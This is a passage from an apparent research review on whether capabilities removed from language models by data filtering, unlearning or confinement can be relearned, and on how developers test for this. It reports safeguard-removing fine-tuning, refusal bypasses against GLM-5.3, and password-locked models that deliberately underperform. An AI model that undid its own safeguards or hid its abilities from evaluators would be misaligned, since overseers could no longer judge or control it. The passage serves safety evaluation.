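| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. When the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the gain remained in the Pythia models. The teacher's preference showed in its outputs as a change in how often it used particular numbers, which a human reader would be unlikely to notice.

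Lee and colleagues' fresh students started from new random weights, which should make this route much weaker. In the plain loop, the teacher and student are the same model, so there is no difference (Δ = 0) to pass on. The risk would be greater if a developer released a restricted model and also published outputs from an unrestricted version with the same starting weights.

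## How hard is it to relearn a filtered capability from real text?

A filtered model that trains on its own outputs can draw only on the little it knows about the excluded subject. Real text is a much better source, because textbooks and journal articles state the missing facts outright. If a filtered model learns slowly even from those, it should learn more slowly still from its own outputs. The amount of training it needs to relearn the subject from real text therefore gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to restore the capability by training it on its own outputs.

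This is an inference, because none of the studies below ran the loop on a filtered model. The experiment with memorised email addresses supports it, since real pairs restored more than the models' own outputs did. The inference is weakest for programming, where a checker can supply information that no training text contains.

### Two passes through 24,000 papers

EleutherAI trained each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of its two main filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The milder filter worked the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that a classifier rated harmless, so it removed only 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

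The researchers tested the models on an exam about biological-risk background knowledge, in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, a model sees all four options together. In the *cloze* format, it sees only the question, and the researchers check which answer it finds most probable. Multiple-choice exams are easy to game (always picking the longest option scored 46% on the original version), so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Before any fine-tuning, the scores were:

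| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The filtered models score close to chance in the cloze format. In the multiple-choice format, they keep at least half of the twin's advantage over chance, perhaps because general biology knowledge is enough to rule out some wrong options.

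To see whether the models could relearn the subject, the researchers fine-tuned them on two passes through 24,453 scientific papers about it, about 300 million tokens in total. This was a demanding test because the exam's questions came from the same collection of papers. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered twin's. A model protected by circuit-breaking instead of filtering returned to the twin's level after only a little fine-tuning.

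Training on 300 million tokens takes little compute. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run the 10,000 steps used here. EleutherAI expects good data to be harder to get, and notes that the exams and collections of papers it drew on cost over $200,000 to make. Training on curated self-generated data would remove that obstacle if it worked.

The team also fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the documents the filter had removed, choosing the ones its classifier rated most relevant. For the same number of tokens, these documents raised scores less than the scientific papers did, especially in the cloze format. This suggests that even human-written text on roughly the right subject can be a slow way to learn particular facts. A filtered model's own text would presumably contain those facts far less often.

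### What unrelated text restored

The published test closest to training on self-generated data used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on WikiText for thousands of steps, and the filtered models' exam scores did not improve. The models with circuit-breaking, which suppresses knowledge, quickly recovered. This is what one would expect if the circuit-breaking models still had the knowledge and the filtered models had never learned it. Klochkov's model similarly recovered news facts after unrelated training.

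This experiment only loosely resembles the loop. The Wikipedia articles were written by people, so they probably contain facts that are new to the model, which makes this a stronger test than training on the model's own unselected text. But nobody asked the model about the excluded subject or picked out its better answers, and those are the steps in the loop that could amplify a trace of the capability. The result is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning won't restore a filtered subject by accident, but much weaker evidence about whether a determined user with a good selector could restore it.

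### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter leaves behind many small traces of the filtered subject. In the corpus Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Only half the tokens in the documents their classifier labeled medical were actually medical.

They measured the effect of both kinds of filtering with a *compute slowdown*. A model's *loss* on a text is the logarithm of its perplexity, so a lower loss means that the model predicts the text better. If a filtered model took an amount of computing C_f to train, and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss on medical text with C_u, then

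slowdown = C_f / C_u

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for the variant of token filtering that replaces medical tokens with a placeholder.

Training data grew in proportion to model size, so training compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any that were trained.

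The models' answers to a question about how adults get botulism show the same difference. The unfiltered model's answer correctly described contaminated food. The answer from the model trained on filtered documents also attributed botulism to food but named the wrong bacteria. The answer from a model trained with token filtering attributed it to "bullying, peer pressure, and social media".

The slowdown measures how little medicine a filtered model knows before fine-tuning. To measure how much training it needs to catch up, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical journal articles until its loss matched that of its unfiltered counterpart. At the largest size, a model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one that had undergone unlearning with RMU. The ratio to the RMU model rose to 3 when the filtered model could read medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict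 them, and to 13 when placeholders replaced those tokens.

Token filtering was therefore only about nine times as hard to undo as document filtering, although its slowdown was more than 200 times as large. A model's initial performance is a poor guide to how much training it needs to relearn the capability. This was even clearer for the unlearned model, whose initial loss on medical text was three times that of the model trained with placeholders but mostly disappeared within a few steps.

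However, larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to their pretraining compute, whichever method the researchers used. Filtering held up better than unlearning as models grew, but an attacker would still need less compute, relative to pretraining, to undo it.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

*Beyond Data Filtering* tested a different approach on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the memory component for biology.

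Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

This method is attractive because it tolerates mistakes in the labels. Once the reserved weights start to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change them most. The researchers measured this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as it would have learned from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. If a data filter had missed the same text,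 the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Larger models retained less of what the unlabelled text taught, though the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

For the Wikipedia model, the researchers then counted how many biology tokens each version needed to match the unfiltered twin's loss on biology articles:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
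| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental articles | 92 million |
| Confining biology to removable weights | 92 million |

The twin was pretrained on about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered models had to be trained on almost two-thirds as much, which is close to learning the subject again. The unlearned model needed less than a tenth as much, as one would expect if it had kept most of its biology knowledge.

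Confinement was no harder to undo than the stricter filter. Its advantage was preserving more of the model's medicine and chemistry, though it slightly slowed learning in general. The confined model relearned biology faster at first than a filtered model of equal general ability, then at about the same rate, so confinement may have removed some of the biology only superficially.

These results also confirm that initial ignorance is different from difficulty of relearning. The slowdown was about 20 for the basic filter and about 100 for confinement, but the difficulty of relearning differed by only 8%.

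The method could also give a developer two models from one training run, the full model for trusted users and a restricted model, without the reserved weights, for everyone else. But in the standard version, even the full model learned biology poorly, only reaching the level of an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser confinement improved the full model considerably but left more biology knowledge in the restricted model.

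### Training against the subject from the start

Glarou and Jaggi report the largest improvement over plain filtering. Like Rathi and Radford, they fine-tuned models on medical journal articles until they matched the unfiltered twin's loss on articles of the same kind. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions:

| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
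| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with active suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

RMU appears to beat document filtering here, unlike in the earlier studies, because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already trained on filtered documents.

At the largest size, active suppression multiplied the amount of text needed for relearning by 20. This advantage grew with model size, whereas the amount needed to undo plain document filtering stayed flat or fell slightly, even though the largest model had trained on nine times as much text as the smallest. All these amounts are small in absolute terms. At 5,000 words per article, 0.1 million tokens is about 15 journal articles and 2.09 million is about 300.

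Suppressing the capability throughout pretraining made it much harder to relearn than suppressing it afterward. When the researchers applied gradient ascent on the same medical documents to a finished 521-million-parameter model, it needed only 6% more tokens to catch up than a model with filtering alone. Applying the same objective throughout pretraining raised the number of tokens needed more than thirteenfold. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect in their password-locked models, which were harder to unlock if the lock had been there from the start.

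One explanation is that a finished model has already organised its knowledge, so late suppression only changes how the model uses it. If suppression continues throughout training, the model might never build the internal features that make medicine easy to learn. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine their models' internals to check this.

The initial damage can also be a misleading measure of how hard a capability is to relearn. Training algorithms keep a running record of past gradients, which steadies each step. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, a small model's loss on medical text ended up 11 points above the twin's, and sharing the record also ruined the model's knowledge of biology. With separate records, the loss was only half a point above the twin's. Yet the two models took almost the same number of tokens to catch up.

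Active suppression increased the compute needed for training by about 2%. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it harmed biology performance somewhat more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering or RMU. Stronger suppression helped only up to a point, after which it mainly damaged general ability. The researchers pretrained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

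### Why one filtered model caught up so quickly

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model matched its twin after 0.1 million tokens, while EleutherAI's had not done so after 300 million. At first sight, these results can't both be right about filtering. Adding the Wikipedia model makes it easier to see what happened:

| | Glarou and Jaggi | *Beyond Data Filtering* | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded subject | Medicine | Biology | Biological-risk background |
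| Parameters | 1 billion | 254 million | 6.9 billion |
| Text for pretraining | Educational web pages | Wikipedia | Mostly web pages |
| Text for relearning | Journal articles | Wikipedia | Scientific papers |
| Finishing line | Loss on journal articles | Loss on Wikipedia articles | Exam accuracy |
| Tokens needed after filtering | 0.1 million | 85 to 92 million | More than 300 million |
| As a share of pretraining | 0.0005% | 2.3% to 2.5% | More than 0.05% |

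Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed a fifth of all tokens and caught 99% of medical documents in a labelled sample, so a weaker filter does not explain the quick recovery. Model size doesn't explain it either. Larger models generally learn more from the same text, so size alone should have helped EleutherAI's model catch up sooner, but a larger unfiltered twin trained on more text about the subject is also harder to match.

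The choice of subject probably explains part of the difference. Medicine overlaps with much of the text that a medical filter keeps. For example, Glarou and Jaggi did not count public health, psychology or pregnancy as medical, and they deliberately kept biology. EleutherAI's exam covers a narrower field, and many of its questions are about specific laboratory findings that a model is unlikely to learn from other text.

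The choice of what loss counts as full recovery seems to matter most. Before fine-tuning, the filtered 1-billion-parameter model's loss on journal articles was only 0.21 above its twin's, so on average it gave each correct token about 81% of the probability that the twin did. Both models had trained mainly on web pages, so neither was well adapted to the phrasing and layout of journal articles. Fine-tuning gave the filtered model some training on that style, but the twin got none. The filtered model closed the gap in two or three training steps, which is far too few to learn medicine.

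Glarou and Jaggi tested this directly in their smaller models. At the point where each model first matched its twin on journal articles, they also measured its loss on the correct answers to medical questions. These are the results for 521 million parameters, as the amount by which the loss exceeded the unfiltered twin's:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | On matching the twin's loss on journal articles |
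|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering with active suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The document-filtered model had caught up on journal prose but was no better at medical questions. It still gave each token of a correct answer only about a fifth of the probability that the twin did. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. RMU's extra effect had mostly worn off by then, so the model performed about as it would have with filtering alone.

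The Wikipedia model fits this explanation too. It also had to reach a target loss on text, but it needed hundreds of times as many tokens to get there. The text for pretraining, relearning and testing all came from Wikipedia, so the filtered model had no new style to learn and could catch up only by learning biology.

EleutherAI's target was harder to reach than Glarou and Jaggi's because it required knowing particular facts. EleutherAI also fine-tuned the unfiltered twin on the same papers, so the twin's score could rise while the filtered models were catching up. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, the target was the twin's loss, which stayed fixed.

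Some of the difference may come from how thoroughly each team tuned its attack. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training settings that brought each model to the target soonest, whereas EleutherAI used one set of settings throughout. Better tuning might have brought EleutherAI's filtered models closer to the twin.

Exam accuracy also has weaknesses. EleutherAI also adjusted the filtered models' internal activity to make them answer a few dozen sample questions correctly. This raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but did not work in the cloze format. The models may have become better at taking the test without learning any biology.

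The two results are compatible because a filtered model can learn to imitate medical prose from a handful of articles but needs far more text to learn the facts. Rathi and Radford also used loss on journal articles to decide when a model had relearned the material, so their comparisons of how much training relearning takes may partly reflect style.

The factual measure is more relevant to the loop. A selector who keeps the answers that sound most medical could quickly make a filtered model write like a journal article. The model would then do well on the measure that took 0.1 million tokens to satisfy, but its answers would be no more accurate.

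By that measure, active suppression looks less impressive than the factor of 20 suggests, though still useful. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the 1-billion-parameter models to 16 million tokens, the actively suppressed model remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered one but ended up level with the token-filtered one. They suggest combining the two methods, but haven't tested this.

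### What filters miss

EleutherAI's blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. If 1% of a 500-billion-token corpus were about the excluded subject, a filter that missed 2% of that text would leave 100 million tokens. That is about the size of the 1% trace that let the small arithmetic models recover through reinforcement learning, but it would be only 0.02% of this corpus.

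Filtering can have a much smaller effect than it did in EleutherAI's models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their filtered model scored 30.8% on an exam of related knowledge, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one and 25% for guessing. They report a 33% reduction in the score above guessing, which means two-thirds of it remained. The filtered model was not significantly worse at general knowledge, prose or code. They left relearning to future work.

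Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well in testing and then fail on real data. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model that followed written instructions. When they used it as a second check on documents that another classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons exam than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents.

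Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels to test how errors affect filtering. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough to learn everything else from the remaining text, but it lowered performance in all areas. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning.

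These experiments used models far smaller than the best models of 2026. Filtering became more effective as model size increased over the range that Rathi and Radford tested, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The studies also used harmless or proxy subjects, and the difficulty of relearning medicine may not match that of relearning weapons design.

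Filtering also seems to remove knowledge more effectively than behaviour. In other researchers' experiments, removing toxic text from pretraining did not reliably make models harder to misuse. EleutherAI suggests this is because a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without specialised knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can remove.

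### Facts in the prompt

Relearning experiments measure only how much training it takes to put knowledge back into the weights. A user who has the right document may not need to retrain the model. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, EleutherAI's filtered models did nearly as well as their unfiltered twin on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of scientific papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Without the abstract, the filtered models did little better than guessing.

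The test probably overstates how much a filtered model could do with real documents. Each abstract contained the answer and nothing misleading, so the task was mostly reading comprehension. To plan a long laboratory project, the model would have to find several documents, notice when they conflict and fill in what they leave out. The unfiltered twin kept a small lead even on these easy questions, perhaps because background knowledge helped it understand the abstracts.

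Circuit-breaking did stop models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering protected against most attacks better than either method alone. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt. *Beyond Data Filtering* did not test confinement this way but expects it to have the same weakness.

A developer that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness. EleutherAI suggests giving trusted users a filtered model together with a database of the missing knowledge, and giving everyone else the model alone. The developer could also train the model to refuse questions on the subject. In Rathi and Radford's tests of one kind of filtering, a model trained with placeholders learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as its unfiltered twin, without refusing many other questions. The filtered model didn't understand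 medical language, but it could still recognise it as unfamiliar.

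## How can a developer tell whether a capability is gone?

A model that never answers correctly on a subject may not have learned it, or may have learned it but no longer show it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a copy OpenAI trained to comply and to be better at biology scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

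A developer can easily recognise a refusal, but when a model tries and fails, the developer has to work out how strongly the failures suggest that the capability is gone.

### What 128 failures still allow

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that would still produce n failures at least 5% of the time is

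p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate still possible (95% bound) | Correct answers in 10,000 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | about 1,700 |
| 128 | 2.3% | about 230 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | about 29 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | almost certainly none |

A model that fails 128 times in a row may still succeed about once in 43 attempts. That rate is enough for a loop that trains the model on its own answers after a checker has filtered them, since Bansal and colleagues' model improved from about 2% to 18% on primary-school problems.

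Testing more problems tightens the limit on a model's average success rate, but not on its success rate for any one problem. As with the *Manufactoria* puzzles, 128 failures on each of 100 problems limit the average to about one in 4,000. But a model with a 2.3% chance of solving one problem and no chance of solving the other 99 has about that average, and the loop could start from that one problem.

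The calculation also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models had intact skills but imitated a much weaker model that almost never solved competition mathematics problems. Sampling would have greatly understated what the locked models could do, so it can confirm that a capability is present but can't rule one out.

A developer who already has a correct answer can calculate the model's probability of producing it without sampling, however small that probability is. This gives only a lower limit on how often the model answers correctly, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model has a one in ten million chance of producing one particular good explanation of dry lips. If 10,000 other good wordings are equally likely, the model explains dry lips correctly about once in 1,000 attempts.

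### What each test can miss

The table shows the typical result of each test for the three states of a capability:

| Test | Suppressed | Trace | Absent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Often near chance | Near or just above chance | Near chance | General knowledge can rule out wrong options |
| Fill-in answers | Often low | Low | No better than guessing | Misses knowledge the model can't yet express as an answer |
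| Thousands of samples | Some successes, or none if the model avoids trying | Rare successes | No better than guessing | Misses rates below about 3/n |
| Loss on correct answers | Can be very high | Slightly below that of a model that never saw the subject | Same as that model | Suppression can look like ignorance |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Often recovers | Little change | No change | Some suppression survives it |
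| Fine-tuning on real text until the model matches its unfiltered twin | Fast | Slower | Slowest | Depends on the text, the settings and the finishing line |
| The same fine-tuning on a model that never saw the subject | Control learns much more slowly | Control learns slightly more slowly | No difference | Such a control may not exist |

Multiple-choice exams are noisy as well as easy to game. On an exam with 1,000 four-option questions, a model that guesses every answer will score between about 22% and 28% 95% of the time. A model that knows 30 of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 27% on average, so its result would look like chance.

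The test format can reverse a comparison between safeguards. In EleutherAI's multiple-choice tests, models with circuit-breaking scored lower than filtered models, so circuit-breaking appeared to exclude the subject better. In the cloze format, the filtered models scored lower. A developer who relied on multiple choice would have chosen circuit-breaking, which a little training on Wikipedia articles later undid.

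Training a model on unrelated text is the easiest way to identify many suppressed capabilities, because the text contains almost nothing about the excluded subject. If a capability returns, most of it must already have been in the weights. If it doesn't return, the developer still can't rule out suppression. For instance, the model that had undergone NPO recovered nothing from a round of training on its own outputs.

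A harder test is to fine-tune the model on half of the excluded facts and test it on the other half. This works best for facts that don't predict one another, such as the genders of irregular French nouns. Learning 500 of them gives no information about the next 500, so a large improvement on the second set means the model already knew those genders. With related facts, the model might be generalising from the half it was trained on.

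Telling a trace of a capability from its absence requires comparison with a model that never saw the material, like the control in the email experiment. Filtering web text can't produce a perfect control, because nobody can be sure that the filter caught everything. Zhang, Neubig and Yue could compare 0% with 0.1% only because a program had generated all their training data.

A developer can also look inside the model with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the model's internal activity. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* used probes on models trained on biological sequences rather than ordinary text, and found signs of knowledge that filtering was meant to exclude. Fine-tuning quickly restored some of it. In the earlier work on protein models, by contrast, undoing strict filtering took far more compute than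 undoing later safeguards. A probe also learns from labelled examples, so its score means little unless it is compared with the same probe's score on a model that never saw the subject.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models often estimated possible harm by counting how many unsafe requests the model refused. That count doesn't measure what the model can do after someone retrains it. Wallace and colleagues instead acted as an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss-120b but couldn't build a similar model from scratch.

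The training relied mainly on reinforcement learning. One copy learned only to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell to almost zero with little effect on its other abilities. Another also practised biology with a web browser, and a third practised *capture-the-flag* puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately insecure program to find a hidden string. The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

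The biology copy improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored below o3 on every one of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it led by a point. It did about as well as o3 in tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. The cybersecurity copy hardly improved, mostly because it managed its time and tools badly rather than because it lacked specialist knowledge.

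OpenAI labels a model "High" if it could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained copies did not reach that level in either field, and OpenAI released the model.

This was a strong test of refusal training but a weaker one of data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well at biology.

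Either the reduction removed little of importance, or the questions didn't depend on what it removed. A version of gpt-oss trained without the filter could have helped to settle this, but o4-mini is a different model. The most obvious way to attack a filter is to train the model on the documents it removed. The researchers didn't do this with gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that it might have produced further gains.

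This reinforcement learning resembled the generate-select-retrain loop, but the biology copy also had a browser, expert-made datasets and material written with o3's help, so we can't credit its improvement to self-training. The capture-the-flag training was closer to the loop, since a computer can check whether the model found the string. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set. Training on easier puzzles barely changed its score on that set, perhaps because OpenAI had already given the model extensive reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on successful solutions from another OpenAI model didn't help either, even after gpt-oss had reworded them.

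### Testing practice in 2026

Few developers have followed this example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models included no tests of deliberately modified copies. It identified no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines is a partial exception because it tested variants of Inkling that complied with harmful requests, with refusals removed.

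Government testing of released models has gaps too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the testers did not remove the model's built-in safeguards, so the results give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits and were not presented as malicious. Its mathematics scores were also 5% to 10% lower without a prompt from Z.AI that specified the answer format, which shows that test results can depend heavily on how a task is presented.

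Z.AI was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, say that vetted security partners evaluated the model first. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the result fits what other researchers have found about refusals. These tests concerned a skill that the model plainly had.

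Official and expert guidance recommends more testing than most developers carry out. Tse and colleagues call testing under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open-weight release. They also recommend retesting after any material change to the training data, training methods, tools or form of release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that a worst-case assessment must include malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in several countries, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights.

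None of these tests includes repeated self-training on an excluded subject. Tse and colleagues list many changes an attacker might make, including fine-tuning, distillation, merging models and editing weights, but they don't list repeated self-training. Ordinary fine-tuning tests don't cover it because they measure what a fixed set of text can restore. A developer could test it directly by running several rounds on a filtered model, with the same selector throughout, and then asking the model about facts that never came up during those rounds. Repeating the test with randomly selected outputs would show what the selector added.

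### Medicine and exams as stand-ins

Most public evidence about excluded capabilities comes from proxies, such as medicine or harmless exam questions related to biological threats. Even Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as benign.

Proxies have strong practical advantages. Researchers can publish the questions, the training data and the models, so others can check the results and try better attacks. Researchers can also use medicine as a proxy when testing small models, which could not show a dangerous capability even without a filter. A proxy can be informative if it covers a step that the real task requires. Wallace and colleagues argue that success at hacking puzzles doesn't show that a model could carry out a real cyberattack, but that failure is good evidence that it lacks some of the necessary skills. Failure is good evidence only if the model is really trying and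 the puzzles need the same skills as a cyberattack.

One objection to using a proxy is that it may differ in breadth from the hazard it stands in for. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that filtering can give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets some niche topics. Medicine is a whole field, whereas a hazard may depend on a few specialised results within science that the developer wants to keep. However, EleutherAI's narrower subject was slower to relearn than medicine was in Glarou and Jaggi's models.

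A filter can also be matched too closely to the exam used to test it. EleutherAI generated its list of blocked terms from the same 24,453 papers that supplied the exam questions, so the filter may have removed the exam's subject matter more thoroughly than it would remove hazardous material described in other words.

Recall is also only part of a dangerous skill. After its extra training, gpt-oss was very good at written biology questions but remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Some of the procedures OpenAI used to test this were written by biologists from their own lab work and weren't available online. A model is less likely to have memorised private questions like these, but outsiders can't check them as easily.

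Proxies could also make relearning look too easy. EleutherAI's experiments would do so if, as it suspects, text on real hazards is much harder to collect than the papers it collected. Nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such text relates to the damage the text could do.

Proxies are therefore better for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Filtering took more text to undo than unlearning did in both medicine and general biology, and it outlasted circuit-breaking on the biological-risk exam, so the same ranking probably holds for some real hazards. There is much less reason to expect that undoing a safeguard would take the same number of tokens for a real hazard as for a proxy. A developer who needs that number has to test the hazard itself, privately and with specialists who can judge the answers.
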